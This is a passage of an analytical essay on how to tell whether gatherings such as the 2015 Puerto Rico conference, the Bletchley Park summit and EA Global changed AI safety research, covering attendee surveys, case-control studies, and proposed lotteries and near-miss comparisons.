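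According to MIRI's second-hand account, Musk donated because he was impressed by how quickly AI researchers were turning to the problem. If so, the conference deserves some credit for whatever the grants achieved. But he was already worried about AI and might have paid for similar research anyway, in which case the later growth may owe more to his money than to the conference.

The grants are not evidence that anyone changed research direction. They averaged about $190,000 per team, far less than Myers estimated it takes to redirect established biomedical scientists. Computer scientists need less equipment and may need less money to change topic. But small grants are most likely to attract people who already want to do the work, and some recipients, including MIRI and Bostrom, had been doing it for years.

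Open Philanthropy (2017) published an update on the grants a year and a half into the projects. A review of grant recipients can show what they did with the money, but not what they would have done without the conference. The update records one career change, that of Dewey, who attended the conference, helped to run the grant competition and then became Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk. He was already working on AI risk at Oxford, so the move did not change his subject.

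### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 was mainly a meeting of governments, though AI companies and researchers also attended. If it influenced research, it probably did so through what governments later funded or required.

Supporters made large claims for the summit. Ciaran Martin, a professor at the Blavatnik School of Government, wrote in the school's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that it "moved the world forward on AI safety". The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how well British government works, noted that governments had agreed to test AI models submitted by developers and that the UK would have a permanent AI Safety Institute.

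In a statement to the UK Parliament, the British government also cited a report on the state of the science, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the Bletchley Declaration, which it called a landmark. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, called the declaration a "rather jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes" and argued that it added nothing to the principles UNESCO and the OECD had already adopted.

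Governments were acting on AI before the summit. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had made AI a political issue in many countries at once. In April 2023 the British government announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI, and the AI Safety Institute grew out of it. Two days before the summit, President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit takeaways* (2023). The United States announced its own safety institute the same week.

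Biden signed the order before the Bletchley summit opened, so nothing said there could have caused it. But the date of the summit may have hurried his officials, since governments like to have something to announce at a summit. The British government also used the months before the summit to press leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. Some of the summit's effects may therefore have come before it opened, and a simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly count them as changes that were already under way.

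The British institute would probably have existed in some form without the summit, because the taskforce existed without it. The summit may have helped to make the institute permanent and to persuade other countries to copy it. The science report is less likely to have happened without an international meeting, because governments had to agree on it somewhere, but they could have done so at a different meeting. The report became the International AI Safety Report, which more than 30 states have endorsed (Gleave 2025, *AI in 2025*).

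A proposal made at the summit also came about later. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who chaired one of the discussions, used his closing remarks to call for an international network on AI safety. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* took his call as a sign of how little the declaration had settled. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to work towards a network of safety institutes, though China was not among them. Zeng may have influenced the agreement, or officials may have thought of a network themselves because they had several new institutes to coordinate.

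The summits later moved away from safety. EA Crux Project's *International AI Safety Summits*, an unsigned reference page, describes a set of safety commitments as the main result of the Seoul summit. In Paris in February 2025, 58 countries signed a statement on inclusive AI, but the United States and the UK did not. India planned its February 2026 summit in Delhi around the impact of AI. The summit series is therefore a poor example of agenda change, though the British institute and the science report have lasted better.

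### Meetings of AI safety researchers

FAR.AI, a research non-profit that Gleave founded, runs a series of Alignment Workshops. In *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024), it wrote that a two-day meeting of 160 people had advanced critical conversations on AI safety and strengthened the community, but it did not include a survey of participants. By December 2025 the workshops had grown to more than 300 people. Gleave recalled that the first one took place only months after ChatGPT's release and that interest in alignment had exploded since then. The workshops may have helped turn that interest into research, but they grew at least partly because of that interest.

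Participants' accounts suggest how such a workshop might help a newcomer. In *My First AI Safety Workshop*, Lim describes having far more conversations than planned at FAR.AI's London workshop. Lim thought selective admissions had created a basic level of trust, because everyone had met a certain standard.

Effective Altruism Global has published more data. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs this conference series for people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. AI safety is one of the movement's main causes, but many attendees work on global poverty, animal welfare or other subjects, so the figures describe a broader group than AI safety researchers.

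CEA made its largest claims in a post for the series' tenth anniversary (CEA, 2025). It reported more than 18,000 attendees and 155,000 "meaningful connections" since 2018, or nearly nine per attendee. Attendees also rated the conferences as five to six times as valuable as their best alternative use of the time.

### What the attendee surveys measure

*The best EA Global yet*, an update on the London conference of October 2021, explains how CEA counts connections. CEA asked attendees to count each person they had met there and would now be happy to ask for a favour. The conference was partly online, so online and in-person attendance can be compared.

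| | In person | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Attendees | about 900 | 630 |
| Share who answered the survey | 74% | 39% |
| New connections per person | 10.2 | 2.4 |
| Likelihood of recommending the event | 9.1 out of 10 | 8.1 out of 10 |

CEA multiplied these averages by the number of attendees to get about 10,700 connections. It expected this to be an overestimate, because more engaged attendees are more likely both to make connections and to fill in a survey. The overestimate is probably small for in-person attendees. If the quarter who did not answer made only half as many connections as the rest, the average would fall from 10.2 to 8.9.

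Double counting could matter more. If two attendees each report meeting the other, their one relationship adds two connections to the total, so the 10,700 connections could represent as few as 5,350 pairs of people.

More connections are also not always better. CEA had doubled the size of the in-person event at short notice and estimated that this added about 3,900 connections. One attendee replied that extra junior participants could raise the count while making it harder for senior people to find someone useful to talk to. CEA's staff largely agreed that connections matter only if they lead to something good, and said they were looking for a way to count the ones that do.

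CEA also asks attendees how likely they are to recommend EA Global to a friend or colleague with similar interests, according to *A reflection on EA Global London* (2025). High scores show that people thought the conference was worthwhile. But participants in the workshops that Hawk and colleagues tested were pleased too, and their number of co-authors did not grow detectably more than the control group's.

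CEA asks attendees to compare the conference with their best alternative, which requires them to estimate what would have happened if they had not gone. Most must have expected the conference to be the better choice, since they chose to go. An attendee may also know that she would otherwise have spent the weekend writing code, but not whom she would have met over the following year.

Surveys can still record things that publication databases cannot, such as whom people met, whether they now plan to apply for a different job, and which project they have decided to drop. The answers are most reliable soon after the event. One CEA organiser said that people surveyed three to six months later often did not remember their conversations. By then, they may also have abandoned plans they made in the excitement of the conference.

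It is harder to find out what attendees did afterwards. CEA (2026) reports that attendance at EA Global rose by 28 per cent in 2025, from 2,294 to 2,943. In the comments on that report, a new staff member wrote that measuring CEA's effect on careers and donations was a top priority, but the work had only just begun.

### Attendees compared with people who stayed away

The most informative study concerns EAGx, a series of smaller regional conferences that CEA supports. In *Case control survey of EAGx attendees*, Fodor and Tidmarsh followed people who went to the Australian conference in September 2023. Fodor and Tidmarsh were on the conference's organising committee, so they had reason to want a favourable result, but they did not find one.

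They surveyed attendees shortly before the conference and again about six months later. They gave the same questions to a comparison group of non-attendees, drawn mostly from the movement's Australian mailing list and Facebook groups. The questions were about recent behaviour and current views. None asked people to judge the conference, which avoided inviting attendees to praise an event they had enjoyed.

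| | Attendees | Non-attendees |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the first survey | 65 | 69 |
| Answered both surveys | 38 | 40 |
| Share of those approached who answered both | 14% | about 3% |
| Movement events attended in the six months before | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| People they could ask for a favour, before | 12.9 | 4.9 |

Over the six months, the two groups changed by similar amounts on 19 of the 20 numerical measures. The exception was donations, which fell by more than half among non-attendees and hardly changed among attendees. The timing of the surveys probably explains this. Some Australians give once a year, near the end of the tax year in June, and only the first survey covered June.

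Survey respondents also rated, from 0 to 4, how high a priority the movement should give to AI risk. The conference had no detectable effect on their answers. This was the study's closest measure of research direction, but it measured opinions about the movement's priorities, not what anyone worked on.

The question about favours is the most informative because it closely resembles CEA's definition of a connection. Attendees at the London conference reported about ten new connections each. If Australian attendees had gained and kept that many, the number of people they could ask for a favour would have nearly doubled. Fodor and Tidmarsh say they can rule out effects larger than about 20 per cent for most of their measures. If that applies to the favours question, attendees made a lasting gain of fewer than about three people each.

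Attendees may have lost touch with their new acquaintances, or gained new ones while losing old ones. They may also have made fewer to begin with, since the Australian conference was smaller and regional. But the contrast suggests that a count at the end of a conference can greatly overstate how many lasting relationships the conference creates.

The study could easily have missed smaller effects. A researcher who commented on it calculated that, with so few people, it had about a 23 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points on one of its scales. Such a difference could mean that a fifth of attendees moved up one step on the scale, for example from taking some action within the past month to taking it within the past week. Detecting it reliably would require around 200 people in each group.

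Other readers objected that many attendees go to these conferences regularly. If each conference keeps people involved for a year or two, their involvement before the 2023 conference would already reflect earlier ones, and the survey would show no change. One of the researchers replied that a large effect on motivation should be stronger in the first six months after a conference than later. That reply is reasonable only if the effect fades quickly. First-time attendees would provide a better test, but the survey did not separate them out.

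CEA's events team found the result useful but did not expect to change its approach. It said EAGx conferences mainly aim to help people find jobs, opportunities and collaborators, and that much of their value probably comes from a few cases. The study was not designed to find such cases. If one attendee in ten made a major change because of the conference, only about four of the 38 people who answered both surveys would have done so.

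### What participants may know

If a few cases matter most, participants' stories become more important. In CEA's anniversary post, Angelina Li describes volunteering at EA Global in Boston in 2017. Amy Labenz, who ran CEA's events, noted that Li had done well, and five years later invited her to consider joining the team. Li doesn't think this would have happened if she hadn't volunteered. Labenz separately recalls meeting Li through volunteering and recruiting her years later.

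This is good evidence that the conference affected Li's career, because two people describe the same chain of events and one of them made the decision. A survey six months after the conference would have missed this effect, and no publication database would contain it. But CEA would presumably have hired somebody else for the job, so the story shows a change in who did the work more clearly than it shows more work being done.

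Participants can also say what they would have done otherwise, which may be better than an outsider's guess. Wache followed up with participants in an AI safety retreat and excluded projects and applications they said they would have pursued anyway. The remaining results included research collaborations, new projects and career changes. One person had shifted focus within their area of work, which is a change of research direction, though perhaps a small one.

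Wache's approach is better than counting everything that happened after the retreat, but participants may not know which opportunities they would have found without it. Wache also sorted their written answers into categories and called that process pretty subjective. The results are strong enough to show that some people believe a retreat changed their plans, and to suggest whose decisions are worth investigating further.

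Testimony about how a gathering changed a whole field is weaker evidence than testimony about how it changed the speaker's own career. Li knows what jobs she was considering in 2022. MIRI's writer knew what people had said to him in San Juan, but not what thousands of AI researchers elsewhere would have worked on without the gathering there.

### Money and publications over time

Research output would be more direct evidence of agenda change than funding, which is a poor substitute. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, funding and research in the field almost never coincide. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, has received about 37 times as much scientific attention as would be expected from its roughly $1 million in grants. In AI governance, funding came before the publications. The grants that followed the Puerto Rico conference are therefore weak evidence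 of how much research it led to.

According to the same analysis, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, with public programmes in countries including the UK, Canada and Australia. This is the best sign of a change on the scale claimed for Bletchley. But ChatGPT had drawn all these governments' attention to AI a year before the summit, and they may have started preparing some of their programmes before the summit took place.

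Publication counts are also easy to misread. AI research as a whole has grown enormously since 2015, so a rise in the number of AI safety papers means little unless their share of AI research has also risen. Labels have changed too, which can look like growth. A paper now described as alignment research might once have appeared under machine ethics or robustness.

Even a sudden rise in AI safety's share would be hard to credit to one meeting. Bostrom's book, the Puerto Rico conference, the first of Musk's grants and the founding of OpenAI all came within about 18 months. Papers can take a year or more to appear, so a rise in 2016 or 2017 could have resulted from any of them.

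Much of the field's growth may not have depended on meetings. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a scholarly study of the community, examines how its ideas developed and spread, concentrating on web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. A student could enter the field through any of these without attending a conference, although some of the people who wrote the papers or paid for the prizes may have met at one.

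## How a claim that a gathering shifted the field can be tested

To test a claim that a meeting changed a field, someone has to say who did what differently, by when, and compared with whom. Suppose 100 people attend a workshop on detecting deception by AI systems, and the organisers later write that it put the subject on the map, a claim that no result could show to be wrong. They could instead have predicted that within two years, at least 15 of the 60 attendees new to the subject would be spending a quarter of their research time on it, compared with no more than five of 60 similar applicants who did not get a place. If the figures are 15 and 14, the workshop probably changed very little, even if many attendees credit it with their new direction.

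That prediction is about the research direction of individuals. Testing a claim that a gathering changed the field's agenda would require predicting the subject's share of all work in the field several years later.

### What to expect from a workshop of 100 people

Evidence from other meetings can suggest how large a change is plausible, but the estimate depends heavily on how that evidence is scaled. Campos and colleagues estimated that Hurricane Isaac lowered each participant's chance of later writing with another participant by 2.4 percentage points. If a workshop with 100 participants raises each person's chance by the same amount, an average of 2.4 more of them will write with another participant.

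The same study also found that the cancellation cost 76 collaborating pairs out of about 8.8 million possible ones. A workshop of 100 people has only 4,950 possible pairs. If it has the same effect on each pair, the prediction is:

> 76 ÷ 8,830,000 × 4,950 = 0.04 extra pairs

That is one new pair for every 23 or so workshops.

The two predictions differ because each political scientist had 4,202 possible partners on the programme, while a workshop participant has 99. The first calculation assumes that a person is as likely to find a collaborator among 99 people as among 4,202. The second assumes that the chance falls in proportion to the number of people, to about 1/42 of its original value.

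Neither assumption is realistic. Nobody talks to 4,202 people in four days, but a workshop participant might talk to most of the other 99, so each pair's chance of collaborating should be much higher than at the large meeting. Workshop participants also tend to share a specialty. Campos and colleagues found that the cancellation lowered the chance of collaborating by 0.0165 percentage points for pairs in the same theme, about 22 times the fall for all pairs. Across the workshop's 4,950 pairs, that gives 0.8 extra collaborating pairs, or up to 1.6 people, which is much closer to the first prediction.

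The Gordon conferences are nearest in size, with 80 to 150 people. Chai and Freeman's estimate for attendees without earlier ties would imply roughly five extra joint papers a year among 100 such people, but it relies on doubtful instruments. Anyone applying an estimate from one meeting to another of a different size has to say how many people each participant will talk to and how likely those people are to make good partners.

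### Why a null result from one workshop says little

Suppose the true effect is 2.4 points. If 100 people attend and 100 similar people stay away, about 18 attendees and 16 non-attendees will go on to collaborate with someone from the list of applicants. Chance alone often produces a gap that wide. Researchers usually want enough people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect at the 5 per cent significance level. Starting from the 15.6 per cent average in the hurricane study, that requires:

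> people in each group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.156 × 0.844 ÷ 0.024² ≈ 3,600

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. Multiplying 0.156 by 0.844 gives the variation between people when 15.6 per cent of them collaborate. The formula divides by the square of the effect, so an effect half as large needs four times as many people.

Reaching 3,600 attendees would take 36 workshops of 100 people each, and the study would also need 3,600 comparable people who stayed away. A study of one workshop, with 100 people in each group, would have about an 8 per cent chance of detecting the effect. It could reliably detect a rise in the chance of collaborating from 15.6 to about 32 per cent. Finding no effect would therefore be fair evidence that the workshop did not double that chance, but very weak evidence against smaller effects.

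The required sample size depends on the starting rate. If only 5 per cent of people would otherwise write with someone on the list, about 1,300 in each group would be enough to detect the same 2.4-point difference. But collaborations involve at least two people, so participants' outcomes are not independent, and the study would need a larger sample than this.

### Drawing lots for places

Admitting applicants by lottery is the best way to deal with selection bias. Fodor and Tidmarsh, who compared attendees of an Australian effective altruism conference with non-attendees, suggest taking about 60 borderline applicants, admitting half at random, and paying both groups to answer a survey six months later. The organisers would lose little, because they were unsure about these applicants anyway. Fodor and Tidmarsh's own survey, of a similar size, cost about A$10,000, including roughly 100 hours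 of work.

With 30 people in each group, such a lottery could reliably detect only a rise in collaboration of about 30 percentage points or more, so organisers would have to repeat it at many conferences and combine the results. The lottery would also measure the effect only on borderline applicants. A molecular biologist who attended suggested accepting 30 people too many and then excluding 30 at random, but acknowledged that this might remove speakers and volunteers. The same attendee pointed out that losing a place can itself discourage people. Someone who stays at home while her friends attend may become less involved than if there had been no conference, which would make the conference look more effective than it was.

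Some organisations that try to build communities or careers have chosen participants by lottery. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs four-day workshops on reasoning, held a small randomised trial in 2012 and then stopped using control groups. Keys explains in *2015 Longitudinal Study* that a trial was expensive because CFAR had to find people who wanted to attend and then keep them away for a year. CFAR instead followed 135 people from shortly before a workshop to about a year after it. The participants felt less stuck in life afterwards, but people may sign up for a workshop when they feel especially stuck, and many would have felt better a year later anyway.

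Animal Advocacy Careers' *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes two larger trials, with plans registered in advance. The charity randomly selected 161 of 321 applicants to be offered an online course and 68 of 134 to be offered a careers call. Six months later, those offered a service seemed to have made more promising changes to their careers. But a reanalysis by another organisation found effects of similar size that were not statistically significant, and more people in the control groups had failed to answer the final survey. The charity also looked up applicants' jobs on LinkedIn, which avoids the problem of missing survey answers.

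NeurIPS, an AI research conference, already has a ticket lottery that might be large enough to detect a small effect of attending. It gave more than 13,000 people tickets in 2019 and still had a long waiting list, according to AIhub's *NeurIPS continues to grow in size and diversity initiatives* (2019). In 2024 NeurIPS again switched to a random draw, this time after reserving places for people with accepted papers. A researcher with the list of entrants could compare what winners and losers later published, at little cost and without turning anyone away for the study. The comparison would leave out most people with accepted papers, though, and it would mostly measure the effect of attending in person, because entrants are offered a virtual pass whether or not they win, according to NeurIPS's *Registration Lottery* page. No published study seems to have used the draw.

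### People who nearly attended

Organisers who will not select applicants by lottery can compare those they narrowly accepted with those they narrowly rejected. Suppose they score applicants out of 100 and accept everyone with at least 70. Someone who scored 69 should be much like someone who scored 71. If 30 per cent of those just above the cutoff work on AI safety 18 months later, and 18 per cent of those just below it do, the programme probably accounts for most of the 12-percentage-point difference. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

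*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) proposes using it for programmes that train people to work on AI safety. These usually last weeks or months rather than days, but they face the same selection problem. Of the 17 programmes Thomas-Walters audited, none had published a comparison group or said in advance how it would measure success, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims.

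Most of the data already exist, because the programmes score their applicants and anyone can look up later jobs and publications. The scores are imprecise enough that applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff are comparable. When a senior researcher reassessed 60 junior researchers on a ten-point scale, the ratings hardly changed on average, but individual ratings typically moved by more than a point.

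The main weakness is again the small number of participants. According to Thomas-Walters, one programme takes 60 people at a time, another 30 and a third 12 to 16, so several programmes would have to combine their data. They would also need past applicants' consent or another legal basis for using the scores. The result would not measure the effect on the strongest applicants, who may gain most from a programme or may be most likely to succeed without it.

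Ryan Kidd of MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, replied that its main aim is to get talented people into the field faster, not to find people who would never have entered it. This can also be tested by comparing how long accepted and narrowly rejected applicants took to find their first job in the field. Kidd also opposed randomising admissions, arguing that AI may reach human-level ability within a few years and that every group of trainees counts. That is a reason not to hold a lottery now, but comparing past applicants would not affect anyone's training.

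Thomas-Walters also raises the problem of displacement. A programme that helps someone get a job adds to the field only if the employer would not otherwise have hired someone equally good. Comparing applicants cannot show whether that is the case, so researchers would have to ask employers about their next-best candidates.

Near-miss comparisons have worked elsewhere. People Lab's *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows’ career trajectories?* used data on more than 2,000 applicants to four US fellowships. Fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than unselected finalists to work in government in the year after the fellowship, and a difference remained up to eight years after the fellowship began. But the programmes may have chosen the finalists who were keenest on government. Azzam, Bates and Fairris (2022) show how misleading a comparison without randomisation can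 be. Their randomised trial of a university programme meant to keep first-year students from dropping out found no effect, while other methods found large benefits. The students in the trial had chosen to take part in it, which may explain some of the gap.

Organisers could also compare attendees with accepted applicants who could not get a visa. Organisers do not control visa decisions, and collecting the data would cost little. But officials do not refuse visas at random, so the comparison should be between people of the same nationality and career stage, which would leave few people to compare at any one workshop. A refused visa also prevents visits to laboratories, so a difference between the groups might not be due to the workshop alone. Access to records is another obstacle, as it was for Chai and Freeman. Physics Today reports that many societies keep details of attendance private.

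### Changing who meets inside the workshop

A single workshop can produce useful evidence if organisers randomly assign its discussion groups. With 100 people in groups of four, each session puts 150 pairs together. Five sessions with no repeated pairs would cover 750 pairs, leaving 4,200 that never shared a group. At Scialog's rates, about 110 of the 750 pairs would team up, compared with about 70 of the other 4,200, and the difference would be obvious. At the rates in the Harvard experiment, the 750 pairs would produce about two joint applications instead of one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

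Organisers could also use assigned groups to test whether discussions change research direction. They might take 40 participants who are open to a new subject and randomly assign half to discussions of deception and half to discussions of interpretability. If each half later publishes more than the other on the subject it discussed, the discussions probably had an influence. The test would require little beyond planning, though participants may resent losing their choice of sessions. It would not show what participants would have done had they stayed at home.

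Sensor badges like those worn at Harvard can record who met. The system described in *Combining sensors and surveys to study social contexts* (2022) needs antennas throughout the venue and participants' consent. It also records closeness rather than conversation, so two people facing each other in a coffee queue count as a contact even if neither speaks.

### Plans, papers and funding decisions

People easily forget what they had planned before a meeting, so organisers could ask every applicant to list the projects they expect to work on over the next year and the share of their time each will take. A year later, someone who does not know who attended could compare the lists with what the applicants did. This might take each person half an hour. Plans often change without a meeting, so the non-attendees' lists matter as much as the attendees'. Applicants may also write what they think the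 organisers want to read, unless the lists are hidden from the people choosing participants. A fixed format would help. Fodor and Tidmarsh asked for plans in a free-text answer and found no pattern they could interpret.

A researcher can test the claim without relying on memory by comparing how far attendees' and non-attendees' later papers moved towards the workshop's subject. For a whole field, *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) offers a possible method. It sorted papers from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, into 113 topics by their wording and tracked each topic's share between 2017 and 2025. A topic's share grew 7.55 times as fast after a paper classed as starting that topic as it did after comparison papers from the same year in other topics.

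The same calculation could compare topics that had a workshop with topics that did not, using only public papers and an analyst's time. Organisers tend to hold workshops on subjects that are already growing, so the comparison topics should have been growing equally fast beforehand. About a third of the ICLR papers did not fit any of the 113 topics, and very new subjects may be especially easy to miss. *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact* (2025) uses difference-in-differences in a similar way, treating the appearance of a new topic as the event and comparing citations of papers on that topic with citations of other papers. A test of workshops could use the workshop's date as the event and the topic's share of papers as the outcome.

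Funders' decisions are easier to date than changes in a researcher's interests. Before a meeting, each funder could write down which subjects it expects to support and how much money it expects to give each, then leave a sealed copy with someone independent. Afterwards it could record when it made each decision and why. This would take a few hours and require some willingness to disclose. According to Kidd, the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has studied MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results.

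The sealed copy should predate the announcement of the meeting, because an approaching meeting can delay decisions, as the Puerto Rico meeting did at GiveWell, or hurry them. A record made the week before the meeting could therefore misrepresent what the funder or government would have done without it.

### Rare meetings with very large effects

Most of these designs estimate averages. Organisers of ambitious meetings can fairly object that a few meetings may matter far more than the rest, just as CEA's events team thinks a few attendees do, and that an average would hide this. Suppose one workshop in 100 leads 200 researchers to take up a neglected problem and the other 99 change nothing. The average is two researchers per workshop, which might justify paying for all 100. But a study of ten workshops would have about a 90 per cent chance of including only workshops that changed nothing.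 The hurricane study was even less likely to find such an effect, because it covered one cancelled meeting of a routine kind.

The objection is strongest when funders or officials attend. Most researchers can redirect only their own work, and doing so is difficult. A foundation's programme officer or a government minister can redirect millions of dollars with one decision, and the money may support hundreds of people who were not at the meeting. If one such person among 80 guests changes her mind, the field may change even if the other 79 carry on as before. Small average effects at meetings of political scientists and biologists are therefore not good evidence against the claims that the gatherings in Puerto Rico and at Bletchley shifted the field.

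They do not support those claims either, and neither does the meetings' fame. Suppose organisers hold workshops on 100 neglected problems. One workshop causes its problem to become a thriving field. Five of the other problems would have become thriving fields without a workshop, perhaps because a new technology makes them urgent. Ten years later, participants in all six fields may remember their workshop as the turning point, while nobody commemorates the other 94. Someone who knew only that a field had thrived after its workshop should put the chance that the workshop was responsible at one in six.

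Dated records could considerably change the estimated chance that the workshop was responsible. Suppose a funder had declined in writing to support the problem before the workshop, then reversed the decision soon afterwards and cited a conversation there as the reason. If such a record would exist in 80 per cent of cases where the workshop was responsible and 10 per cent of cases where it was not, finding one would raise the chance from about 17 to 62 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why one document written at the time can be stronger evidence than many recollections.

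Funders could also publish a list of every meeting they pay for, with its aim, before it takes place, so that people can't pick out only the successes afterwards. After some years, anyone could count how many of the meetings' subjects had grown faster than similar subjects without a meeting. If meetings sometimes have very large effects, dramatic rises should be more common among the listed subjects than among the comparison subjects, even if most meetings achieved nothing.

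A bolder funder could choose 20 neglected problems that seem equally promising and draw lots to decide which ten get a workshop. This would test effects on fields directly, because the comparison would remain valid even if attendees influenced colleagues who stayed at home. The funder would have to pay for ten workshops and wait years for the results, and some researchers might move between the 20 problems. The trial might also miss a rare effect. If each workshop had a one-in-ten chance of transforming its field, there would still be about a 35 per cent chance that none of the ten did.

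For a meeting that has already happened, the best remaining evidence may be where work on its subject first increased. If the meeting caused the increase, it should have begun among attendees, their students and the people their funders supported, and only later appeared elsewhere. If work increased just as early among groups with no connection to the meeting, something else probably caused the increase.
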